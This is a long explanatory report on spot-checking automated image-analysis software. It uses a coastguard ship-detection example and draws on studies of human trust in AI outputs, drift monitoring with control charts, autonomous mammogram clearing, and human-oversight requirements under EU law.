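Rare failures are even harder to learn about from experience. A presentation on the National Academies website gives the example of a failure that affects 0.1% of cases and that the typical user never sees. An analyst who checked 600 outputs would still have a 55% chance of never coming across it.

People also have to recognise an error before they can learn from it. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo asked three people per pair of photographs whether both showed the same person, without showing them the software's answer. Their agreement was moderate on pairs the software judged correctly (a kappa of 0.51), but no better than chance on the 363 pairs it got wrong (−0.05). If ships are like faces in this respect, two analysts could check the same tiles and form different ideas of how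 often the software fails.

### Correcting outputs or marking them right or wrong

An analyst can mark an output as wrong, or she can also replace the false box with a new one. Drawing the new box gives engineers better training data, but it may lower her trust in the software more than its errors justify.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 153 online workers each reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers drew boxes on the photographs and presented them as the output of a human face detector. Eighteen of the 90 outputs were wrong, about half of them false boxes and half missed faces. One group said only whether each output was right. The other corrected the boxes, and the researchers told this group that the detector would learn from the corrections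 between rounds. To make this believable, the website paused for 45 seconds after each round.

The researchers also varied when the errors appeared. The detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some workers, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. After each round, workers estimated the detector's accuracy, and the researchers subtracted the true figure from the estimate. At the end, workers rated their agreement with three statements about trust.

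Workers who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of accuracy and lower trust ratings than those who only marked outputs right or wrong. This was true even when the detector seemed to improve in response to their corrections. The effects were modest, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% in trust ratings. The researchers suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them, whereas correct outputs needed no work. Workers may also have found the corrections a nuisance.

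The two groups did different tasks, and only one of them believed that the detector was learning. A later paper by the same researchers, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separated these two factors. Its first experiment divided 107 workers into four groups. Two groups corrected boxes and two only marked outputs. In each pair, one group expected the detector to update and the other did not. The detector's accuracy was 80% in every round.

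Telling people that the detector was learning made no detectable difference. Compared with people who marked outputs, those who corrected boxes thought the detector had deteriorated more, but this difference was barely statistically significant. Their accuracy estimates and trust ratings were not significantly lower. Honeycutt and colleagues still state in the abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which describes the 2020 results better than the new ones. Two of the new experiment's four groups came from the 2020 data, so it is not an independent replication.

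The clearest result was that, on average, people in all four groups thought the detector was less accurate in the third round than in the first, although its accuracy had not changed. Simply marking outputs right or wrong did not prevent this. An analyst's feeling that the software "has been getting worse lately" is therefore a reason to check the records, but poor evidence of drift.

### Different results with text

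The 2026 paper also describes two experiments in which a program decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each decision. There were three rounds of 15 passages, and the program was again right 80% of the time. One group reviewed the program's answers for quality control. A second corrected the answers and rated the highlighted words, and a third did the same but also chose better words.

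This time, the program's perceived accuracy rose over the three rounds, both among 144 online workers and among 94 computing students who saw the rounds in varying orders. Correcting the answers or changing the words had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy or trust.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the kind of feedback explains the contrast. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box means repairing an obvious mistake. Choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel like teaching the program to choose words as the user would. Earlier studies they cite also found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it.

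That explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is untested because the experiments did not vary subjectivity on its own. The passages also had objectively right answers, since each came from one subject or the other. Another difference is that the text program highlighted words to explain its decisions, while the face detector gave no reasons. The highlighting may have made the text program's mistakes seem more reasonable, much as written explanations led people to accept wrong answers in the Australian experiment with conservation articles.

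### How this affects the form of a spot check

Deciding whether a tile contains a ship is closer to finding faces than to choosing relevant words, so the coastguard should plan for the less favourable result. Its analyst already marks a ship's position before she sees the output, so a correct output takes her about as much work as a wrong one. If remembering extra work causes the distrust, this procedure should reduce it. The engineers can use the positions she marks, and if they also need exact outlines, someone else can draw them later.

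The case for separating correction from checking is only moderately strong. In the experiments, a fifth of the detector's outputs were wrong, compared with about one in 50 of the coastguard's "ship" outputs. The coastguard's analysts would have far fewer boxes to correct, though each error might stand out more. The online workers spent less than 15 minutes on the task and did not depend on the detector. In an organisation that refuses to use good software, letting people correct it might even help, if it gives them a sense of control.

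However it runs the checks, the coastguard should calculate accuracy from the recorded answers, because people's impressions of accuracy drifted down with images and up with text while true accuracy stayed the same. Showing analysts the tally after each round would also give them a more reliable guide than memory.

### Stated and observed accuracy

A duty officer may have two accuracy figures for the same software, one from the developer's tests and one from the coastguard's spot check. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how people combine such figures. In their first experiment, 1,994 online participants used information about 40 pairs of speed daters to predict whether one person in each pair would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their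 own.

The researchers told some participants that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95% of earlier cases, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same answers from the model. Halfway through, a screen showed each participant their own score on the first 20 cases and the model's score, which was always 80%.

Before this screen appeared, people switched to the model's answer more often if they had heard that the model was 90 or 95% accurate. The stated accuracy had a much smaller effect afterwards, accounting for 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from about 6%. Offering ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

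Two further experiments varied the score on the screen. When the score was 100%, people still followed a model with a stated accuracy of 90% more than one with a stated accuracy of 60%. When the score was 55%, this difference disappeared, but a larger gap in stated accuracy, between 50% and 90%, still had an effect. A higher score on the screen also increased trust, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

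People had good reason to disregard the stated accuracy of 90% when the model was right on only 11 of 20 cases, because a model with that score is very unlikely to be 90% accurate on cases of that kind. A score of 16 out of 20 is much weaker evidence. It is consistent with any accuracy from about 56% to 94%, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind about a model with a stated accuracy of 70% or 90%. Yin and colleagues warn that a few unlucky cases could make people distrust an accurate model.

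Rechkemmer and Yin found the same tendency in their larger set of comparisons, again using the speed-dating task. They set the observed accuracy on the first 20 cases at 55% or 95%, and the stated accuracy at 60% or 90%. Once people had seen the observed accuracy, it affected their willingness to switch about four times as much as the stated accuracy did. Confidence scores had no detectable effect. Rechkemmer and Yin call this reliance on 20 cases potentially irrational.

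In both studies, people saw the "observed" accuracy in an on-screen summary but did not find out which answers were wrong. The results therefore apply more to officers who read a spot-check result than to analysts who find the errors. They suggest that officers will take a local result seriously, which is useful when the developer's test images differ from the coastguard's. But officers may give a check of 20 tiles as much weight as a check of 300 unless the number of tiles and the plausible range appear beside the percentage.

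*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, found that people followed a model's predictions more when they saw a stated accuracy than when they saw none, even if the stated accuracy was only 50%. The effect was smaller when they saw the accuracy as a frequency, and people then trusted a model with a stated accuracy of 50% almost no more than one with no figure. The coastguard could therefore write "about 10 of every 100 'ship' outputs beside piers are wrong" instead of "90% accurate".

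### Comparing the software with oneself

People in Yin's first experiment followed the model more after the feedback screen, even when the stated accuracy was 95% and the screen showed only 80%. If they had compared only those two figures, their trust should have fallen. Yin and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people seemed to compare the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. But when the model's observed score was far below its stated one, at 55% against 90%, even people who had scored below 55% did not follow it significantly more.

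This comparison can improve decisions. If an analyst finds 80% of ships in test tiles and the software finds 95% of the same ships, she should give its answer more weight when they disagree. Yin's team suggest asking people to make their own predictions first so that they learn how accurate they are. The coastguard's analysts already judge first, but they need to see their scores on test tiles with known answers to learn from this. Their rate of disagreement with the software does not show who was right.

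In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. He compared each radiologist's average confidence without AI to their average accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. A match one standard deviation closer went with about half a percentage point more improvement. That is small, but the average improvement was also only half a point, from 90.1% to 90.6%.

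These are associations, so they do not show that teaching radiologists about their own accuracy would help them use AI. The result was also weaker under some other reasonable methods, such as measuring how well confidence matched accuracy separately at different confidence levels. The experiment tested AI assistance, not spot checks, but it suggests that people's judgement of their own ability deserves attention along with their judgement of the software.

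### Early errors and first impressions

Two analysts can check equally good outputs and still form different opinions of the system because one of them sees an error early. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes an experiment that varied the order in which people saw a system's errors. Experts who began with a good impression adjusted their trust as they used it. Experts who saw errors early had low trust throughout and said they would not want to use the system again. Novices overestimated the system's accuracy regardless of the order, apparently because they did not know enough to notice its mistakes.

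The coastguard's analysts are experts, so whether they happen to see a false alarm early on could have a lasting effect on their trust. At an error rate of 2%, about 18% of new analysts would see a false alarm in their first ten "ship" tiles, and the rest would see none, even though they use the same software. Experience with novices would not reveal this problem, since novices trust the software too much whether or not they see an early false alarm.

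Experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology suggest that an automated aid's failures affect people's trust and checking more strongly than its correct advice does. Participants ran a simulated industrial process with the aid's help. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this effect in *Misuse of automation*, where they varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed and whether this was its first or second failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report a similar imbalance from two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

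It is reasonable for an error to affect trust more than a correct output does, because one error in 20 checks rules out a perfect system, while the 19 correct outputs rule out very little. But analysts may make up their minds after one early error, even though one error in 20 checks is consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. New analysts could start with 100 past tiles that include two known false alarms, neither of them among the first few, and see the full spot-check result before they form a view. The coastguard should tell them that it arranged the set, and should leave these tiles out of its error estimates.

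### Showing trainees how the software fails

Trainers can also deliberately expose people to an aid's failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail.

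Those who had experienced the missed alarms later checked more carefully when the aid was silent, and made fewer omission errors (failing to act because the aid has not reported a problem). They did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they made just as many commission errors (following wrong advice). With only 24 people in the experiment, a modest improvement in commission errors could easily have gone undetected. Still, the results suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

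For the coastguard, a missed alarm is a missed ship and a wrong diagnosis is something else marked as a ship, so trainees should practise on both kinds of error. Practising only on rocks wrongly marked as ships may teach them to question boxes but not to search "no ship" tiles more thoroughly. The result also fits the Sandia finding that a general warning about missed targets did not help people find them.

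*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid when it is wrong. Experts are susceptible to both. These findings are consistent with the Berlin experiment, in which experience of missed alarms reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. According to the review, complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, so the coastguard may gain more by giving analysts uninterrupted time for spot checks than by adding another training session.

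### Random checks, chosen examples and plain descriptions

Random checks are a slow way to teach anyone where software fails. A trainee who looks at nine random "ship" tiles from the coastguard's sample has only about a one-in-six chance of seeing a false alarm. Nine well-chosen tiles could show her several pier footings that the software has mistaken for ships, along with real ships at the same piers.

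*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes a lesson that teaches people when to rely on an AI in a text task. A learner works through nine examples chosen to show how the AI's abilities compare with her own. For each one, she either answers or leaves the decision to the AI. She then sees the right answer, the AI's answer, two similar examples, and words typical of this kind of case. Finally, she writes herself a one-sentence reminder of when to rely on the AI in future.

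A trainee who writes the rule herself may remember it better, but she could easily write the wrong one. After seeing errors on pier footings at low tide, she might write "don't trust it in harbours" and start rejecting correct outputs from anchorages with no piers. The trainer can catch this by asking her to predict whether the software will be right on several new harbour tiles. Hand-picked examples also give a false idea of how common errors are. If the software is wrong on four of the nine tiles, it seems to fail 44% of the time, but only about 2% of its "ship" outputs are wrong. The lesson should state the real error rate for piers and for other places.

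A team can also tell people about the weakness. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends that descriptions of an AI's behaviour be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps a person decide whether to rely on an output and, if it is wrong, what to replace it with. A simple one is short and easy to remember. A significant one covers a common behaviour or one with serious consequences, so that people do not have to memorise every oddity.

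For the coastguard, such a description might read, "Beside piers, about one 'ship' output in ten is wrong. At low tide, check that the object has a pointed end, because the software can mistake pier footings for ships." This takes a few seconds to read, and a duty officer who never opens a tile can use the first sentence. A trainee who has never seen a pier footing from above would benefit more from the examples.

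Random checks should come first, because neither the examples nor the description can reveal a fault that the coastguard does not yet know about. A later software update may also remove the pier problem or create another. The coastguard can then turn what the checks find into short descriptions for everyone and sets of examples for people who judge images. It would still have to test how well its own staff learn from this material.

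### How much of the evidence is direct

None of the experiments in this section followed working analysts through a real spot-check routine and compared their trust with the software's accuracy before and after. The face-detection experiments are the closest in form, because people verified boxes on images and then estimated accuracy. But the participants were online workers, the detector was simulated, and one output in five was wrong. Martin's radiologists were professionals working with real AI predictions, but they were using the predictions to diagnose X-rays rather than spot-checking them. The results on stated accuracy come from speed dating and deception detection, and the results on training come from simulated industrial processes.

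In any spot check where the checks are independent and people recognise the errors, 20 clean checks are too few to justify strong trust. The claim that spot checks will bring analysts' trust into line with the software's accuracy is an inference, and the evidence on memory, first impressions and failures gives reason to doubt that this happens automatically. Showing everyone who relies on the software pooled results for each kind of image seems more likely to achieve it than personal experience of checking.

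The coastguard could test this with a small survey. Before the first round of checks, it would ask officers and analysts how many of 100 "ship" outputs they expect to be correct, both beside piers and elsewhere. It would ask the same about "no ship" outputs, then repeat the questions after people had done the checks or read the results. If individual changes in the trust gap have a standard deviation of eight points, a little over 20 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an average change of five points.

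Something else, such as a well-publicised false alarm, could change people's minds in the same period. To allow for that, the coastguard could give the results to half of its stations first and compare them with the rest, although this would require more people. It should also include some outputs it knows to be wrong, to see whether people who expect more errors beside piers reject more of the wrong outputs there.

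## Acting on errors and reporting the results

The coastguard's first round of checks found six false alarms among 300 "ship" tiles and no missed ships among 300 "no ship" tiles. The coastguard should have decided how to respond to such a result before anyone opened a tile. Once the results are known, a manager who depends on the software can explain away each error as an exception, while one who dislikes it can treat a single rock marked as a ship as proof that it doesn't work.

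### Rules to fix before checking begins

Switching off the software after one error would be too strict. If the coastguard can accept ships in 0.2% of its "no ship" tiles, software that just meets this standard would still produce at least one missed ship in 45% of samples of 300 tiles. But correcting one tile and moving on would be too lax, because each missed ship in the sample represents about 247 tiles. The rules below fall between these extremes. Their numbers are illustrative, and an organisation should choose its own according to how much harm an error could do.

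| What the checks find | What the coastguard does |
|---|---|
| One confirmed error | Corrects the output, tells anyone who acted on it, and looks at neighbouring tiles and at earlier and later images of the same place. |
| Three or more errors from one site, or with one apparent cause | Widens the sample by checking 80 fresh random tiles from that group. |
| More than 5% of the fresh tiles wrong | Has people read all the group's outputs, back to the date the fault began. Sends new outputs from the group to a person until engineers repair the fault, then reprocesses the old images. |
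| Errors mostly just above the threshold | Raises the threshold for that class and checks a fresh sample. |
| 14 or more false alarms or three or more missed ships in one round, with no known cause | Returns to full human reading until engineers find the cause. |

Following the last rule would mean reading all 80,000 confident tiles, which would take more than 1,300 hours at a minute per tile. The coastguard therefore needs to know in advance which analysts could do it, or whether a two-second look at each tile would be good enough for a while.

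The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), advises each department to name one person responsible for monitoring and to set its own sample sizes and limits according to clinical risk. If radiologists disagree with the software more often than before, the department might check more images or temporarily suspend the software. In the college's example, the disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, and the department reviews the affected cases and monitors all pneumothorax findings more closely. The college gives no sample size for this example, though the significance of the rise depends heavily on it. With 100 images per audit, a rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance, whereas a rise from nine to 24 in audits of 300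 images would be hard to explain that way.

### A cluster at one harbour

Four of the coastguard's six false alarms were among the 40 "ship" tiles beside piers. Suppose all four came from one fishing harbour, which supplied 12 of those 40 tiles. If every pier tile were equally likely to be a false alarm, all four would come from that harbour about once in 185 times. But the coastguard would have noticed a cluster at any of its many harbours, so it needs more evidence before concluding that this one is more prone to false alarms.

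The harbour produced 240 of the month's 6,000 "ship" tiles. The coastguard draws 80 at random from the 228 that nobody has checked and finds 20 false alarms, a rate of 25%, with an interval from 16% to 36%. It should base the harbour's error rate on these 80 tiles alone. It noticed the first 12 because they contained so many errors, so including them would probably overstate the rate. The coastguard also checks 100 tiles from other piers and finds one false alarm. Its warning that one "ship" output in ten beside piers is wrong gave an error rate that was too high for most piers and far too low for this harbour.

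An engineer then traces the false alarms to an old pier. The harbour removed its deck in April, and at low tide the footings now stick out of the water in a row about as long as a trawler. The coastguard considers raising its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, but decides against it because, among the 80 fresh tiles, the change would have sent only five of the 20 false alarms to a person, along with 24 of the 60 real ships. An analyst reads the harbour's remaining 148 "ship" tiles in two and a half hours, then goes through earlier batches back to April. The coastguard tells its duty officers which of their patrols went to the pier because of false alarms.

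From then on, a person reviews every new "ship" output from this harbour, while the rest of the coast stays automated. The engineers could make the software ignore the area around the old pier, but it would miss any boat moored there, so after the repair the coastguard has to check the harbour's "no ship" tiles as well as its "ship" tiles. For the "ship" tiles, it could require 93 fresh checks with no more than one false alarm. Software with a 5% error rate would pass this test only about 5% of the time. Once the repaired software passes both checks, the coastguard can run it on the old images.

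The published false-alarm rate for the round stays at six in 300, because the 180 extra checks all came from piers, where the coastguard already suspected a problem.

### Drift and a simple control chart

The software at the harbour had not changed, but the pier had. Jeon and Tian's team studied this kind of drift in wildlife photographs. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 camera traps for at least six months each and divided the pictures from each trap into periods of about 30 days. To measure how much the mix of animals changed from one period to the next, they added up the changes in each species' share of the pictures, ignoring the sign:

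shift = Σ |share in this period − share in the next period|

The result is 0 if the species mix stays the same and 2 if the two periods have no species in common. One camera averaged 0.12 and another 0.77.

A change in the mix of species can change the overall error rate even if the software recognises each species as well as before. Suppose it correctly identifies 98% of deer and 80% of badgers. If 90% of the pictures show deer and 10% show badgers, its overall accuracy is 96%. If the mix changes to 60% deer and 40% badgers, its accuracy falls to 91%. A team that tracks only the overall rate might retrain a model that has not deteriorated.

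Retraining can also make a classifier less accurate. At 20 of the traps, the team retrained a species classifier in the ordinary way on all the pictures labelled so far, then tested it on the next period. Its average accuracy, counting every species equally, was 53%, compared with 76% for the original model. Retraining with a method designed for scarce and uneven data raised accuracy to 82%. At eight traps with more than a year of pictures, models whose training stopped after a quarter of the periods were right on 73% of later pictures, compared with 83% for those whose training stopped after three-quarters. The models were tested on different later pictures, so the gap isn't purely due to the extra training.

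Jeon and colleagues also tested whether they could use the model's confidence to tell when an update would help. This worked about as well as random guessing, which is a good reason to have people check a sample regularly. However, the study included only pictures in which a detector had found an animal with a score above 0.8, so it provides little evidence about missed animals.

A control chart helps a team to tell drift from ordinary variation. It plots the error rate from each round in order, with a line at the usual rate p and an upper limit above it. For n checks per round, the standard limit is

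upper control limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a usual false-alarm rate of 2% and 300 checks per round, the limit is 4.4%, so 14 or more false alarms signal that something has changed. If nothing has changed, only about one round in 300 will cross the limit, or one in 25 years of monthly rounds. But if the true rate doubles to 4%, each round has only a 32% chance of crossing it, and the coastguard will need about three rounds on average to notice.

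If the coastguard adds a second rule, to investigate whenever two rounds in a row have 11 or more false alarms, its chance of noticing a doubling within two rounds rises from 53% to 65%. Suppose the monthly counts are 6, 4, 8, 5, 11 and 12. None reaches 14, but the last two would trigger an investigation under the second rule. The coastguard should estimate the usual rate from several stable rounds, because a single sample of 300 gives only a rough figure. Where accuracy varies with the season, comparing this May with last May is more useful than comparing it with April.

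The chart works badly for missed ships, because a normal round contains none. If 0.1% of "no ship" tiles contain ships, a sample of 300 will include three or more of these tiles about once in 280 rounds, so three is a reasonable limit. But even if the rate rises fivefold, only about one round in five will reach that limit. The coastguard should also add up its results over a year, and keep testing its analysts, since fewer reported misses may just mean the analysts have become less observant.

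Some changes show up without any checking. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system changed the contrast of the images. The AI then flagged nearly half of the examinations for recall, three times as many as before. A new threshold for the upgraded system brought the recall rate back to what clinicians expected. The coastguard could plot the daily share of tiles marked "ship". A sudden jump would deserve attention, but a steady share doesn't prove that the labels are still accurate, because new false alarms can offset newly missed ships.

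### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and about 97% of the mammograms are normal. On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that can report a clearly normal mammogram without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. Vara (2026) calls this the first certificate of its kind for breast imaging and says that using the software in this way depends on national guidelines. American regulators had already authorised software in 2018 that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal scans without a clinician, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

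The cleared mammograms are like the coastguard's confident "no ship" tiles. Vara says a monitoring system called ATMON supervises the software at each site. ATMON sets and tracks the site's operating point (the setting that determines which examinations the software clears), and monitors changes in mammography equipment, system health and daily performance signals. In a longer post, chief executive Jonas Muff says it also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. According to Vara, when the signals move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to having radiologists read every examination. Neither announcement gives the limits or the conditions a site must meet before automatic reporting can resume.

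Acting site by site makes sense, as it did for the harbour. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes a comparable system whose performance varied between scanner models and which may need a separate setting for each.

Vara does not say in either announcement whether radiologists re-read a sample of the cleared mammograms. The company's instructions for use may require it, but a screening programme should ask whether anyone does it before signing a contract. Vara says it has tracked every clinical case since 2019. That is valuable for spotting changes in the software's behaviour, but it does not mean that a radiologist has looked at the image.

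The signals that Vara lists would probably reveal a scanner upgrade like the one the college describes, but they are much slower to reveal missed cancers. If a site normally finds six cancers per 1,000 women, and a fault makes the software clear a tenth of them as normal, the site will have found about 54 cancers instead of 60 after 10,000 examinations. That difference is well within ordinary variation. A programme would need results from roughly 130,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

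Re-reading a small random sample would not solve the problem either. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, an editorial by Yao and Chae (2026), discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, in which sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% but missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If software cleared 7,000 of 10,000 examinations and missed 2.7% of 60 cancers, one or two cancers would be among the cleared examinations. A random sample of 300 cleared examinations would have about a 7% chance of including a missed cancer, and the radiologist would still have to notice it.

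By the rule of three, reviewers would need to re-read about 30,000 cleared examinations without finding a missed cancer to rule out a rate above one per 10,000. A national programme could reach that number by pooling re-readings from its sites. It could also re-read a larger share of the mammograms that only just qualified as normal, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Without such a check, most missed cancers would be found when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screening but before the next appointment is called an interval cancer. A programme can match cancer diagnoses to the mammograms its software cleared and ask radiologists to look at those images again. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, did this for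 119 interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme. Radiologists judged that 37 of the mammograms (31%) showed visible signs of cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases, radiologists classed eight as missed and another ten as showing small but significant signs.

Many interval cancers were not visible at screening, so a count of them overstates the number of reading errors. Radiologists who know that cancer followed may see signs they would have missed at screening, so reviewers should get these mammograms mixed with others from healthy women. The result also comes too late to protect the women who developed cancer.

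Vara cites a large German study, PRAIM, as an important part of its evidence. In that study, radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. But as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested software that supported two human readers, and the radiologists chose when to use it. Vara also funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. The results are good evidence that the software can help radiologists, but they don't show what happens when no radiologist checks the images.

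Independent radiologists have been cautious about autonomous reading in general. Eight months before Vara's announcement, the Royal College of Radiologists described autonomous AI in Britain as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" in *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), but said it could play a greater role in time. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that the radiologists interviewed saw a use for AI in reading mammograms under human supervision.

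The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* supports AI as a second reader but finds that nobody has produced the evidence needed to replace the radiologist. It describes interval-cancer results as still awaited in every trial, which is out of date. The Swedish MASAI trial of 105,915 women, the subject of Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026), has since reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, but the apparent improvement could be due to chance. The AI in that trial assisted the radiologists rather than replacing them.

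Muff argues that a past study cannot guarantee how software will perform on new equipment or in a different population, so someone has to keep monitoring it. The college agrees and wants a single national monitoring system, partly to allay concerns about companies "marking their own homework". Radiologists whom the vendor does not employ could partly address those concerns by reading a random sample of the mammograms the software cleared.

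### What a published report should contain

A spot-check report should let readers work out how much the result proves without trusting the author. It should first identify the software version, threshold and dates, and give the number of outputs in each group. It should then explain how the team selected the outputs it checked, and separate random checks from targeted ones. The number checked should include any outputs that nobody could settle as right or wrong.

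The report should describe the checkers' experience and say whether they work for the vendor. It should also say what they could see before they gave their first answer, who checked their work, and how they scored on images with known answers. It should count false alarms and missed targets separately and give an uncertainty interval for each. It should end with the response rules, the action taken and anything still to be done. An organisation should publish every round of checks, because publishing only the good ones would mislead readers.

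Here is a specimen for the coastguard's first round.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outputs covered | 80,000 confident tiles from May: 6,000 "ship" and 74,000 "no ship". People reviewed another 20,000 doubtful tiles and found 2,000 ships. |
| Selection | A computer drew 300 tiles at random from each confident group. |
| Checkers | Five coastguard analysts, none of whom helped to build the software. Each judged a tile before seeing the output. A second analyst, also without the output, judged every disagreement and a random tenth of the other tiles. |
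| Checkers' accuracy | They found 40 of 50 ships in test tiles (80%, plausible range 66% to 90%). |
| False alarms | 6 of 300 "ship" tiles (2.0%, plausible range 0.7% to 4.3%), or about 120 of all 6,000. |
| Missed ships | None in 300 "no ship" tiles. If analysts notice 80% of missed ships, up to 1.2% of these tiles, or about 920, could still contain one. |
| Unsettled tiles | None. |
| Response | Four false alarms came from one harbour, which triggered the rule for clusters. Of 80 more "ship" tiles from there, 20 were wrong. The cause was an old pier without its deck. |
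| Action | Analysts have re-read all "ship" outputs from the harbour since April and now review every new one. Engineers are working on a repair. |

A duty officer needs a shorter version: "About 2 of every 100 'ship' reports were wrong, and probably at least half of those errors were at one harbour. We found no missed ships, but we could still be missing up to one ship in ten." The officer may not welcome the second sentence, but an officer who reads only "no missed ships found" may send a search team home too early.

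### The NGA's label and model accreditation

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already labels intelligence products made by machines. Its then director, Frank Whitworth, told a conference that the agency puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around these products. A grid shows whether software analysed the image, distributed the product or did both, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. Software fills in the template's details for each product. The agency has not made the template public.

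Whitworth said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know when no person has touched a product so that they can assess it and ask further questions. The label is useful for that and quick to read, but nothing in the public description suggests that it includes an error rate. A commander who sees it knows that nobody checked the image, but not whether such products are wrong one time in ten or one time in 1,000. The agency could add a line from its latest spot check, such as "6 of 300 checked outputs of this kind were wrong".

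The agency's pilot programme for accrediting computer vision models should supply some of the missing evidence. When the programme began, Whitworth said accreditation would provide a standard way to evaluate models, manage risk and identify areas for improvement, but SpaceNews reported that many specifics were still undecided. He also warned that adversaries would try to confuse the models. A model that passes its evaluation can still fail if an adversary changes its camouflage a month later, so spot checks complement accreditation. Accreditation could require spot checks and lapse if a model's error rate crosses its control limit.

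### Human oversight under European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to disregard or reverse an output or stop the system.

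The article does not generally require a person to review every output, and it does not prescribe spot checks. A monitoring system like ATMON could be part of the oversight it requires. But people are unlikely to notice that software is missing cancers if nobody looks at the examinations it has cleared, so having a person check a sample of them would make the case for compliance much stronger.

The EU has postponed the article's start date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, so The Next Web calls Vara "early rather than compliant". That date doesn't apply to every high-risk system, and many uses of image analysis, such as sorting wildlife photographs, would not normally count as high-risk.

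Having a person in charge may achieve little. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, criticises common assumptions about oversight without offering a legal interpretation. One is that a system will hand over to a person when it meets something unusual. That did not happen with the old pier, because the software scored its footings as confidently as real ships, so no tile went to an analyst. Another assumption is that a person who makes the final decision is free of the machine's influence. The EDPS cites an experiment with 27 radiologists whose accuracy fell significantly when an AI made wrong suggestions about mammograms.

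The EDPS also says that human oversight cannot make up for poor software. People may lack the time or knowledge to catch its errors, and a company that relies on people to catch them may test its product less thoroughly. Explanations do not always help either, since a clear account of a routine decision may give people false confidence in an unusual one. The EDPS still recommends showing confidence scores and reasons to the people in charge. That advice needs testing for each system because such displays often failed to help in experiments.

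People who check automated output may lack the practical authority to correct it. In Poland, a program sorted unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff issued automated debt notices without proper review because management measured them by volume. The European Data Protection Supervisor adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: people need a way to intervene, the information to judge an output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit their role.

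The EDPS is mainly concerned with oversight before a decision takes effect, but its conditions also apply to spot checks, which often come afterwards. An analyst who has to clear 60 tiles an hour, and whose manager complains whenever a harbour goes back to human reading, will soon learn to report fewer errors. The coastguard can counter this by giving the decision to suspend automation to someone not responsible for meeting its processing targets, and by letting any analyst ask for a wider sample without a manager's approval.
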